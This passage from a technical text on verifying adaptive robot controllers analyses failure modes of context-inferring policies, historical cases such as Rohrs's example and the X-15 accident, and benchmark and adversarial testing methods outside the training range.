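If the encoder averages the last 50 estimates, the loop stays stable only if b rises steadily by no more than about 2.7% per step. At 3% per step, the average lags enough for b/b̂ to reach 1.94, and the state grows by 13% per step. The rate of change is then outside the training range, even though all the values of b may lie well inside it.

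Rapid Motor Adaptation's training conditions changed so rarely that about 82% of its 50-step histories contained no change. A load that slides around several times per second would produce histories that were rare in the encoder's training. Benad and colleagues hold each context fixed for a whole episode and warn that errors in their learned model can impair adaptation when the dynamics shift rapidly.

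If the estimate keeps moving in one direction while the prediction error keeps the same sign relative to the input, the encoder is lagging. A single jump in the context looks the same at first, but the error disappears once the window contains only data from after the jump.

### Wrong actions that mislead the encoder

Even in a familiar context, the controller's own mistakes can break the assumption that deployment histories resemble those in training.

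Suppose b = 1 and x = 3, and the actuator cannot deliver more than 1 in either direction. The encoder receives the commanded input rather than the delivered one. The controller commands −3.6, which is larger in magnitude than any command in the encoder's training data. The actuator delivers −1, so the encoder infers b̂ = 0.28, and the controller then commands −11.2. The actuator again delivers −1, and the estimate falls to 0.09, which the encoder's limit raises to 0.2. An excessive command lowers the estimate of the motor's strength, which makes the next command more excessive. In this run the state still reaches zero after seven steps, because the actuator's limit also restricts the harm these commands can do.

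This failure shows up as an estimated operating condition that drifts towards one end of its range while the commands grow and the plant's response does not. A designer can prevent this particular failure by giving the encoder the input the plant actually receives, if the machine measures it.

### A delay that no context value represents

With one step of actuator delay, the small plant becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t−1).

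No value of b can represent the delay, so a better encoder would not help. Even if the controller has the exact value of b and applies u = −(1.2/b) x, the loop's characteristic polynomial is z² − 1.2z + 1.2. Its roots are 0.6 ± 0.917i, with modulus √1.2 ≈ 1.095, so the oscillations grow by about 9.5% per step.

A fixed gain gives the polynomial z² − 1.2z + bk, which is stable when bk lies between 0.2 and 1. With k = 0.5, the loop is stable for b between 0.4 and 2, so the delay also invalidates the fixed gain's certificate, which covered values of b up to 4.4. The fixed controller with memory from the first section does worse and diverges once b exceeds about 0.66.

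The adaptive controller is still the worst of the three. It is designed for bk = 1.2 in every context, so it fails in all of them. If its designer had chosen 0.6 instead, and b were known, the state would shrink by 40% per step without the delay and by about 23% with it. Inferring the context removes one source of uncertainty, but the controller still needs some margin for the others.

The result is far worse when the encoder has to estimate b, because the encoder divides the effect of the previous input by the current input. With b = 1, x(0) = 1, a correct first estimate and no earlier input, the next eight estimates are 0.2, 0.2, 4, 0.2, 0.2, 1.01, 0.2 and 0.2, and the state reaches −586 after nine steps. If b were known, the magnitude of the state would not have exceeded 2.3 by then. The wrong estimates cause large inputs, which make the next estimates wrong. An estimate that keeps jumping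 across its range while the machine has not changed is a sign that no single context fits the data.

### Rohrs's example

Researchers in adaptive control encountered this problem in the early 1980s, soon after the field's first general stability proofs. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) observed that all these proofs relied on a restrictive assumption about the plant's structure. In continuous time, the designer had to know the plant's relative degree (the number of poles minus the number of zeros). In discrete time, the delay had to be a known whole number of sampling periods. The delayed small plant violates the discrete-time assumption because its controller was designed for the wrong delay.

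Their example uses a controller u = k_y y + k_r r, where y is the plant's output and r is the command. An adaptation law adjusts the two gains so that the output follows a reference model, 3/(s + 3). The designer believes the plant is 2/(s + 1), but the real plant also contains the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a heavily damped response about fifteen times faster than the modeled part.

If the assumed plant were correct, the loop would be stable for any fixed k_y below 0.5, however negative. The Routh criterion, a standard stability test for polynomials, shows that with the real plant, the loop is stable only for k_y between about −17 and 0.5. The gains that would make the assumed plant match the reference model are k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. This k_y is well inside the stable range, so a fixed controller with those gains would have worked.

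The adaptation law causes the instability. It changes each gain by integrating the product of the output error and a measured signal. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes a and c and a phase difference φ, their product averages ½ac cos φ, and the gain drifts at that rate for as long as the sine waves last. Rohrs and colleagues simulated several cases.

| Command r | Disturbance at the output | Result |
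|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, but k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3.0 | Same, but slower |

At 16.1 radians per second the real plant lags by 180 degrees, so the correction reinforces the error. In the first case the loop became unstable while both gains were still within the range where the linearized system is stable. In the last two cases the gain drifted out of range. Smaller disturbances only delay instability, since the time it takes to develop is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance. If a disturbance causes failure after ten minutes, one a tenth as large would take nearly 17 hours, and most tests would end before then.

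The 1983 MIT report of the same title by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. But the 1985 version accepted these algorithms where something else guarantees stable control, such as a switch to a known backup controller.

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström said he thought the argument about infinite gain missed part of the problem, and he blamed insufficient excitation. A constant command can determine only one parameter, so two adjustable gains can drift along a curve of equally good values until the unmodelled dynamics matter. A sufficiently large command at a low enough frequency would determine both. If no such command is present, he suggested adding a probing signal or pausing the adaptation, much like the remedies described earlier. He summed this up as "don't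 fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation can help, but pointed out that the signals that destabilized their example also count as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure. The excitation has to be at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances.

According to a 2021 timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society, researchers first modified the adaptation laws to counteract these instabilities, then proved that signals stay bounded under bounded disturbances, and much later obtained guaranteed robustness margins. One of the later results, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, covers linear plants whose states the controller can measure. It uses a projection that keeps the adapted parameter within a boundary. The encoder's limits of 0.2 and 4 are a crude version of the same idea. The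 delay example shows that limits alone are not enough and that the proof has to include the unmodelled dynamics.

Only part of this applies to a policy with fixed weights. An encoder that reads a window of 50 steps uses no older data, so it has no integral that can drift for hours. But its estimate still forms a feedback loop with the plant, where an unmodelled lag can also make a correction increase an error instead of reducing it.

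### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving adaptive control killed Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. He was flying the third X-15 built, a rocket-powered research aircraft and the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal flight accident of a crewed aerospace vehicle with such a system.

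The accident began outside the adaptive system. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* attributes its start to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, which spread into the aircraft's guidance and control. According to a NASA timeline, at 10:33:39 Adams reported that the controls felt "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he reported that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, the kind of sustained oscillation a feedback loop produces when its gain is too high for the conditions.

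The system therefore became unstable just when the aircraft had left the spin and still had to recover from the dive. NASA says the system contributed to the accident. Signs of the weakness had appeared earlier. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the system's benefits as well as divergent motions that occurred when the gain exceeded its critical value and the controls saturated.

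The accident shows verifiers how several assumptions can fail together. An electrical fault is not a flight condition that adjusting a gain can compensate for, and normal flights do not produce a history that includes a spin followed by an inverted dive. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the accident's circumstances in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, and used the lessons to design an adaptive controller with a stability proof. Such a proof would have removed one contributor to the accident, but not the fault that began it. Adaptive control has since returned to crewed spaceflight, and NASA says the system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

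### What smoothness guarantees just outside the range

A guarantee does not have to end exactly at the edge of the training range. Suppose that at the edge each step multiplies the size of the state by at most ρ, and that this factor changes by at most L per unit of context. The plant is then stable for at least a distance

(1 − ρ)/L

beyond the edge. For u = −0.5x at b = 4, ρ is 0.8 and L is 0.5, so the guarantee extends by 0.4, to b = 4.4. For the adaptive controller with b̂ held at 4, ρ is 0 and L is 0.3, so it extends by 3.33, to b = 7.33. These match the exact limits. For a neural network, L has to include the encoder's response to histories it never saw, and it may be so large that the extension is negligible.

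Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use smoothness to predict the return a policy would earn near a training context c₀. Their starting point is the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a, c) = E[ R + γ Q(s′, a′, c) ],

where Q is the total discounted reward after taking action a in state s in context c, R is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. Since the transitions in context c are unknown, they replace the next state f(s, a, c) by its linear approximation,

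f(s, a, c₀) + ∂f/∂c · (c − c₀),

and treat the reward similarly. The result is the context-enhanced Bellman equation. For smooth dynamics and a smooth policy, its solution differs from the true Q by at most a constant times |c − c₀|²/(1 − γ). The bound therefore falls quickly close to the training context, and doubling the distance makes it four times as large.

The same approximation can produce training data for new contexts without running the plant in them. On the small plant, the derivative of the next state with respect to b is u, so replacing x′ with x′ + 0.5u turns a transition (x, u, x′) recorded at b = 1 into a transition at b = 1.5. The result is exact because the plant is linear in b. For most plants, the result is approximate and holds only near the recorded context.

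In a grid world where the context is the probability of slipping, Chapman and colleagues measured an error that grew as the square of the distance, as the theory predicts. On control tasks, policies trained on the artificial data did about as well in most cases as policies trained in real neighbouring contexts, and both beat ordinary training on a pendulum with varying gravity. The advantage did not last at large distances. Ordinary training worked best for a simulated running robot once its target speed exceeded 2.6. That test is also weak evidence about hidden operating conditions, because its context changes the goal and not the plant.

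The theorem needs much more than smoothness. The policy must receive the true context, which has to stay fixed for the episode, so encoder errors and sudden changes fall outside it. The learner must also know the derivatives with respect to the context. The most restrictive condition is on the discount factor, which for deterministic plants must satisfy

γ < 1 / [(‖Df‖ + ‖D²f‖ · |c − c₀|)(1 + L_π)],

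where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the dynamics and L_π limits how sharply the policy responds to its input. On the small plant ‖Df‖ is at least 1.2, and u = −1.2x for b = 1 makes L_π at least 1.2. So γ has to be below 0.38 at best, which gives a reward five steps ahead less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. With a discount factor that low, even a state that grows by 60% per step has a finite discounted quadratic cost. An accurate prediction of the return is therefore no proof of stability.

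### Actuator inversion

The correct action can change abruptly even when the dynamics change smoothly. The small plant is linear in b, but the correct gain, 1.2/b, grows without limit as b falls towards zero and is large and negative just below zero. Chapman and colleagues' result on near-optimal policies assumes that a good policy with limited sensitivity exists. It also assumes a convex set of contexts, so a set that contains b = 1 and b = −1 must contain b = 0, where no input has any effect. A wiring fault that flips the actuator's sign involves no intermediate context, and a derivative at b = 1 provides no evidence of the fault.

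Averaging the gains for the two cases does not help either. The correct gains are 1.2 for b = 1 and −1.2 for b = −1, so their average is zero and the state grows by 20% per step. Benad and colleagues call this kind of change actuator inversion and built a benchmark around it. Its tasks include some in which a simulated robot's motor commands have the opposite effect in some episodes, and some in which two control channels swap places. They call a set of contexts overlapping if one policy that ignores the context can do well in all of them, and non-overlapping if every memoryless policy that ignores the context does clearly worse in at least one.

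In DMA\*-SH, an encoder compresses a window of recent transitions into eight numbers, called the context. A hypernetwork turns the context into weights for small modules inside the policy, the value function and a model that predicts the next change of state. The encoder and hypernetwork learn only from that model's prediction error. Because the context sets weights, it can multiply the policy's internal signals instead of being one more input beside the state. This suits inversion, where the correct action for b = ±1 is −1.2 · sign(b) · x.

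Each method was trained on 20 contexts. The scores in the table are scaled to the range of possible returns and combine results from the training contexts and from new contexts inside and outside the training range.

| Method | Use of the context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago | Recurrent memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Concat | True context, as an input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
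| Decision Adapter | True context, through generated weights | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA\*-SH | Inferred context, through generated weights | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Adaptation adds only 0.05 to the score of domain randomization where one policy can serve all contexts, but nearly doubles it under inversion or swapped channels. DMA\*-SH also did better than two methods that received the true context. Its code carried less information about the context than the codes of simpler versions of the method. This fits the earlier finding that a controller may need only a little information about b, in this case mostly its sign.

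These results show that a policy can learn to handle an inversion that its designers anticipated. The inversion factor has only two values, so the contexts outside the training range presumably have new values of the other variable, such as the mass or the length of an arm. The results don't apply to an encoder trained only on positive b. On the small plant, without the encoder's lower limit of 0.2, the one-step formula would give b̂ = −1 after a single step and the controller would recover, but a trained network has no such formula.

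The scores are also average returns in episodes with a constant context. Benad and colleagues note that with short, noisy windows, a small inference error can select the wrong mode and make the behaviour unstable. If the small plant has b = 1 or −1 and the controller uses a gain of size 0.7, the right sign halves the state at each step and the wrong sign multiplies it by 1.9. A single wrong step does little damage, but errors from a sliding window tend to persist because consecutive windows share most of their data. Ten wrong steps in a row would multiply the state by more than 600.

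## Testing outside the training range

Proofs rarely cover conditions far outside the training range, so a verifier usually has to find out by experiment where an adaptive controller stops working. The tests need careful design because a controller may cope with a large change in one variable but fail under smaller changes in two at once. Timing can matter too, since a robot may walk well with a load it has carried from the start but fall if the same load is added mid-stride.

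### Choosing what to vary

The simplest test starts at the edge of the training range and moves one context variable outwards until the controller fails. On the small plant with the adaptive controller from the previous section, tests at b = 5, 6 and 7 would succeed and a test at b = 8 would fail. Repeatedly halving the interval between 7 and 8 would then lead to the true limit, 7.33. This method assumes a single boundary, but a trained encoder may extrapolate badly at b = 5 and well at b = 6, so the verifier should also test between the successes.

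Published tests often try only one or two values outside the training range. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, a legged robot trained on a nominal range failed all five trials with a 15 kg payload and all five on oiled plastic. After retraining with about 30 minutes of real data per condition, it succeeded in four trials with the payload and five on the plastic. The original policy's payload limit is therefore below 15 kg, but the trials don't show where. In *CARO* (2026), a four-legged robot trained with at most 3 kg added still walked with 8.5 kg, while a baseline policy fell with 6.5 kg.

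Changing one variable at a time misses failures that occur only when several variables change together. Let b again be a motor's strength s divided by its load m, with training values of s from 0.4 to 2 and m from 0.5 to 2. Raising s to 3 with m = 1 gives b = 3, and lowering m to 0.3 with s = 1 gives b = 3.3. The controller works in both cases. It fails when both changes are made at once, because b is then 10 and each step multiplies the state by −1.8. A grid with 21 values per variable needs 441 tests for two variables, but about four million for five. *ROBOGATE* (2026) therefore samples adaptively to locate the boundary between success and failure, instead of using a fixed list of scenarios.

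The verifier should also change the context during a run. The adaptive controller handles any constant b from 0.2 to 4, but as shown earlier, a jump from 0.2 to 4 after the first step can make the state 26 times its initial size. If b changes one step later, the state is already zero and stays there. But b̂ is still 0.2, so if a push then moved the state to 0.1, the controller would send it to −2.3. A good test therefore varies when b changes and disturbs the plant afterwards.

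Comparing matched runs can separate the effect of a change's timing from the difficulty of the new condition. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, ran robot-arm policies three times on each case: without a change, with the change in place when the affected instruction began, and with the same change arriving while the arm was moving. The difference between the last two runs is the effect of timing. Over 1,526 cases per policy, changes to the scene or the camera lowered the success rates of ten policies by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. Changes to what the robot saw lowered success rates by 5.4 points less when they arrived in mid-motion than when they were in place from the start of the instruction. The timing of physical changes, such as moving the target or pushing the arm, had no detectable effect.

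Most of these changes affected visible objects, so the result may not carry over to a hidden payload, and on the small plant timing can determine the outcome. The test design does carry over, including two of its details. Pakdamansavoji included runs in which nothing changed, to measure the simulator's own variation, and 290 of 293 kept the same outcomes. The tests also continued after the affected instruction, and policies that completed it despite the change were still 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one.

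Some tests should add variation that no value of the context can represent. *RoboAda* (2026) includes tests with six steps of delay, constant offsets in the commands, weakened joints, a drop in command gain to 30% during a run, and objects that look normal but weigh 100 times as much. None of these is visible before the robot acts. The experimenters ran all methods on the same episodes and fixed every setting before the final runs.

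Whether a result in these tests counts as a failure depends on the claim being verified. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents one policy for many robot bodies. The policy switched from rolling to walking when the experimenters locked a robot's wheels during a run, but it failed its first trial on an unfamiliar two-legged body. Success on later trials is of little use if one fall could destroy the robot.

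### What the comparison policies isolate

A low score outside the training range may mean that the encoder is wrong, that the policy responds badly to a correct estimate, or simply that the task is harder. Three comparison policies help to tell these apart:

- A policy that ignores the context but trained on the same conditions shows what adaptation adds.
- A policy that receives the true context shows what the encoder's errors cost.
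- A fixed policy trained for robustness shows whether adapting is still worthwhile. If it does better, the adaptive policy may be safer without its estimate.

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) calls the first two "Agnostic" and "Oracle". It also uses separate contexts for training, validation and the final test, which avoids reusing test contexts.

On the small plant, the factor by which the state changes per step shows how the comparison works.

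| Condition | True b | Inferred b, limited to 0.2 to 4 | Fixed gain, u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| b = 8 | 0 | 1.20 (grows) | 2.80 (grows) |
| b = 1, with one step of delay | 1.10 (grows) | Grows much faster | 0.71 |

At b = 8, the controller succeeds when given the true b, so the encoder causes the failure. With the delay, giving the controller the true b does not help, so the control law itself needs more margin, as the fixed-gain controller has.

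Performance with the true context is a less reliable benchmark for neural policies. The formula 1.2/b is correct for every b, but a network trained on b from 0.2 to 4 has to extrapolate when it is given b = 8. It may do worse than a policy that infers a value within its training range.

A small benefit from the true context can also mean that the test barely requires inference. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) measure how much knowing the context improves a prediction of the next state when the current state and action are already known. In a grid world with a hidden wind, the improvement was 0.87 nats (a unit of information) across all interior positions, with every wind treated as equally likely. At the positions a randomly moving agent visited, it was only 0.08, because the wind had blown the agent towards one side and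 its position already revealed most of the relevant information about the wind. Moving the agent to a random place every two steps raised the value to 0.72. In another grid world, where actions sometimes failed, the value was about 0.06 however they measured it, because the hidden variable had little effect on the next state.

Smirnov and colleagues did not train any policies, so their results do not measure how control performance would change. The warning still applies to the small plant, because good and bad encoders would look alike over a long run at rest. Pushing the plant regularly would avoid this.

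An average over a whole run can hide differences between performance under normal and altered conditions. In *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation*, Stein Brito and McNamee (2025) repeatedly changed actuator strength by up to 50% and then restored it. A baseline trained with such changes earned more reward than their adaptive method while the actuators were normal, but less while they were altered, when its median normalized reward was 0.36 against 0.60 for the adaptive method. Their method updates network weights as it runs, so it is not a context-conditioned policy with fixed weights. The support for it comes from these tests and not from the theorem they state, in which the control error shrinks by a factor γ = 1 − ηα² + ηL² per step. Because α is a lower limit on the model's response to an action and L is an upper limit, γ cannot be below 1, so the theorem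 does not show that the error shrinks.

### GRAM

*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested an adaptive policy, a robust policy and a combination of the two on the same robot. The combination, also called GRAM, adapts when its encoder is confident and shifts towards robust behaviour when it is not.

The robot was a Unitree Go2 with four legs. All policies trained in simulation on flat, solid ground, with these ranges:

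| Context variable | Training range |
|---|---|
| Friction, relative to nominal | 0.05 to 4.5 |
| Added mass on the body | −1 to 3 kg |
| Strength of each of the 12 motors, relative to nominal | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Bias in each of the 12 joint angles | −0.1 to 0.1 radians |

GRAM's encoder reads the last 16 steps, about a third of a second, and estimates a vector z of eight numbers, as in Rapid Motor Adaptation. It also takes random numbers as input. Training pushes its output towards the correct z whatever the random numbers are, so the estimates agree on histories like those in training and may disagree on others. In use, the encoder draws eight estimates and computes their mean μ and total variance v. The policy then receives

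ẑ = (1 − α) z_rob + α μ, with α = exp(−β max(0, v − δ)),

where z_rob is a vector of zeros. Queeney and colleagues set δ so that α is 1 for 90% of histories from the training range, and β so that α falls to 0.01 at the 99th percentile of v. Even in familiar conditions, about one history in a hundred therefore makes the policy ignore its estimate almost completely.

The policy learns what to do at z_rob during training. Some simulated robots receive the z for their true context and train as usual. Others receive z_rob while an adversary network learns to push them in the directions that most reduce their reward. The roles alternate, so one policy learns both kinds of behaviour.

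In use, the policy often receives a blend of μ and z_rob, which this training does not cover directly. On the small plant, a blend of two stabilizing gains is also stabilizing, because the stabilizing gains form an interval. A neural policy may not have this property, so a verifier should also test intermediate values of α. The variance measures only how unfamiliar a history is, so α can stay at 1 if a new condition produces a familiar history, as the constant push that looked like a weak actuator did in the previous section.

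The simulated tests covered conditions near and far outside the training range. The near conditions were a 6 kg load, a 5° incline, 5 cm rough terrain and a frozen back hip joint. The far conditions were a 9 kg load, a 10° incline, 10 cm rough terrain and a randomly chosen frozen joint. The scores are average returns for following a commanded speed, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Policy | In range | Near | Far |
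|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual (teacher-student) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Robust (adversarial training) | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM's training, without the move towards z_rob | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Separate adaptive and robust policies, with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Far from the training range, the contextual policy did no better than one that ignored the context, so its estimates no longer helped. GRAM came close to the better of the contextual and robust policies at both extremes. Most of its advantage seems to come from the joint training, because removing the move towards z_rob lowered only the far score, and only by 0.03. The switched version scored 0.41 in the far tests, compared with 0.59 for a robust policy alone, apparently because the switch did not select the robust policy often enough or soon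 enough.

Each policy had to walk the real robot six metres, five times in each of seven conditions. In the four easier conditions, all 60 trials succeeded, with average times of 8.2 seconds for GRAM, 8.7 for the robust policy and 9.4 for the contextual one. The contextual policy was slowest even on the unmodified robot on level ground, which Queeney and colleagues attribute to differences between simulation and reality. Because of such differences, every hardware test is at least partly outside the training range.

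The three harder conditions produced these successes:

| Condition | Contextual | Robust | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Many of the contextual policy's failures happened when conditions changed within a trial, for example at the first step onto the foam or the slippery board. A test that started the robot on the foam might have missed these failures. The robust policy failed by getting stuck, because it had learned a cautious, wide gait.

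The samples are small. At 95% confidence, fifteen successes in fifteen trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, and five successes in five trials are compatible with a rate of up to 45%. The contextual policy was clearly worse than the other two. The difference between the robust policy and GRAM could be due to chance, since three failures scattered at random over their 30 trials would all occur in the robust policy's trials about 11% of the time.

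The ranking also depends on the training range. Queeney and colleagues retrained the policies in simulation with added masses of up to 9 kg instead of 3 kg, then tested them with 9 kg. The contextual policy now did best and the robust policy was too cautious, the reverse of the earlier result. A robust policy may therefore do better at some payload only because the adaptive policy had not trained with that payload. If the operator can foresee heavy loads, widening the training range may be better than adding robustness. This would not help with conditions that nobody foresees, and GRAM's robustness to those depends on how well the adversary's pushes approximate them.

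### SPARC

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) trained policies to drive cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and tested them in far more contexts than Queeney and colleagues could try on a real robot. Their method, SPARC, simultaneously trains one policy with the true context and another with an inferred context, whereas Rapid Motor Adaptation trains them in two phases.

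About 500 cars were scored by how unusual their combination of mass, size, drive train and other features was. The most typical 80% were used for training, and the remaining 100 or so, including a racing kart and a pickup truck, were the test cars. The table gives the percentage of test cars that completed a lap on each of three tracks. The last column comes from a separate test on Grand Valley, after a game update changed the simulated physics.

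| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya | Grand Valley, new physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Observation and history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 72.8 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 | 81.6 |
| SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 | 97.1 |
| True context | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 91.3 |

The update is a particularly convincing test because the experimenters did not choose the change and no context variable described it. SPARC's completion rate was 98.1% before the update and fell by one percentage point, while Rapid Motor Adaptation's fell by almost 14.

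The policy with the true context completed at least 99% of laps with familiar cars on every track, but it did worst with unfamiliar cars on two of the three tracks. This fits the concern that a network can misuse a context value it has never received before. Grooten and colleagues suggest another reason for a similar result in a different test. Their true-context policy receives no history, which may contain useful information beyond the listed context.

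SPARC did not always perform best. On Catalunya, the two simpler policies trained without context had faster average laps. On the Nürburgring, the policy with the true context completed slightly more laps. Grooten and colleagues also tested simulated walking and running robots with wind ranges twice as wide as in training. On the one-legged Hopper, SPARC's average return was 1,348, compared with 1,367 for the policy with plain history and 1,710 for the policy with the true context. On the two-legged Walker2d, SPARC had the highest average return at 2,528, but a policy without memory reached 2,496, and the standard errors were over 200.

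A more controlled test varied the engine power and mass of a single car. Training used 75% to 125% of the normal values, and the test grid ran from 50% to 150%. Outside the training range, SPARC completed 99.9% of the test runs and Rapid Motor Adaptation 99.2%. With 21 values per variable and three training runs, these percentages correspond to 1 and 8 failures in 960 test runs. Rapid Motor Adaptation failed mostly when the car was light and its engine powerful, the kind of combination that also makes the small plant fail at b = 10. Its failure rate for those cars was much higher than the overall 0.8%.

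The tests did not include a policy trained specifically for worst-case robustness, so they do not show whether SPARC would beat one. Each car also kept the same properties throughout a lap, so the tests provide little evidence of how SPARC handles the sudden changes that caused many of the failures in Queeney and colleagues' trials.

### Searching for failures

Grids and random samples don't take into account how the controller responds. A search can use those responses to look for the conditions most likely to cause a failure. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested walking controllers on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in this way. They trained a second network by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that would make the robot fall.

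Shi and colleagues began with a simple controller that uses only its current sensor readings. The robot walked on flat ground in simulation while forces of up to 100 N pushed its body. Four standard tests with constant, random or brief pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the learned search made the robot fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the robot fall with a joystick, and only three succeeded.

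The next controller was much stronger. It has a recurrent memory and had walked through underground courses in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition. The search could vary three things, within limits that Shi and colleagues based on experience in the field:

| What the search varied | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways; 0.5 rad/s turning |
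| Error in the estimated roll, pitch and yaw | 3° |
| Force on each foot | 15 N |

None of these could change by more than a tenth of its limit per 0.02-second step. In a separate measurement on flat indoor ground, the error in the robot's estimate of its orientation had peaked at almost 3°, so the limit was realistic.

When the search combined speed commands with orientation errors, the robot fell on flat ground, both in simulation and in a real trial, which a safety stop ended before impact. When Shi and colleagues scaled the same orientation errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up. Within these limits, any two kinds of disturbance together could make the robot fall, but no single kind could, so testing each kind separately would have suggested that the controller was safe.

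The same kind of search also made a model predictive controller fall on a simulated Unitree A1, so the weakness was not limited to learned controllers. Randomized training was not enough to prevent it either, since another policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 N still fell under a learned sequence within that limit.

Shi and colleagues continued to train the stronger controller in simulation, with a 5% probability of facing the learned disturbances instead of random ones. A new search found no disturbances that made the retrained controller fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the real robot also withstood the new disturbances. Retraining changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s. Shi and colleagues warn that using too many such disturbances in training can make a controller overcautious.

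In other tests, retraining fixed only the weaknesses the search had found. Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a simple controller without sideways pushes. The first search found that it was vulnerable to pushes to the left. Retraining made it more resistant to those, but a second search found that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. A second round of retraining improved its resistance on both sides.

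Later work has extended this approach and shown its drawback. The robust policy in Queeney and colleagues' comparison used this kind of adversarial training and performed worst of the policies inside the training range. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies a similar search to humanoid robots, disturbing observations and actions together and learning when a few disturbances do the most damage. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) found that without adversarial training, a two-legged robot's success rate fell to 12% at the highest level of command noise. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) report from the robot maker ANYbotics that rare failures can persist in commercial robots even when average performance is high. Their method predicts which terrains and events are likely to be dangerous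 and trains more on those.

### What the absence of failures is worth

A single fall refutes the claim that a controller never falls, if it happens under conditions the claim covers. A fall in simulation refutes the claim only for the simulator until someone reproduces it on the real machine, as Shi and colleagues did. A claim about the probability of falling is harder to refute by searching for failures. The simple controller fell in every trial with the learned disturbances, but that is not its failure rate in ordinary use. The 1,000 standard trials without a fall are still evidence that falls are rare under random pushes of the kind tested.

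A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, because the search may be weak. In Shi and colleagues' study, the standard tests and 97 of the 100 volunteers found nothing wrong with a controller that the learned search could always defeat. Even a learned search failed when the researchers changed its objective from causing a fall to minimizing the controller's reward, because it learned to make the robot walk badly instead. Each successful search also tends to settle on one way of causing a fall, and Shi and colleagues give no guarantee of finding the others.

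A verifier can check a search by first running it on a controller with a known weakness, such as the one trained without sideways pushes. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist. If it finds the weakness, its failure to find others is stronger evidence, but still not proof.

The same caution applies to fixed stress tests. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in 200 episodes with a sudden loss of friction or in 200 with a 50 N push. If the episodes were independent, each result gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate for disturbances drawn in the same way. Neither bound covers a push while friction is low.

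Tests at finitely many points can amount to a proof if the result cannot change much between them. For u = −0.5x on the small plant, suppose a verifier measures the multiplier at b = 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 4.2, and finds that its size never exceeds 0.95. Every b in this range is within 0.05 of a tested value, and the multiplier changes by 0.5 per unit of b, so its size stays below 0.98 throughout. These 38 tests therefore prove stability for every constant b from 0.5 to 4.2. For a neural policy with an encoder, the bound on how much the result can change between tests may be too loose to prove stability with a practical number of tests.

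## Detecting an unfamiliar context and falling back

Tests outside the training range show where a policy fails, but they cannot cover every context it may encounter. An alternative, called runtime assurance, is to leave the learned policy uncertified and instead certify a monitor that raises an alarm, a rule for switching, and a fallback controller that takes over after the alarm.

### The Simplex argument

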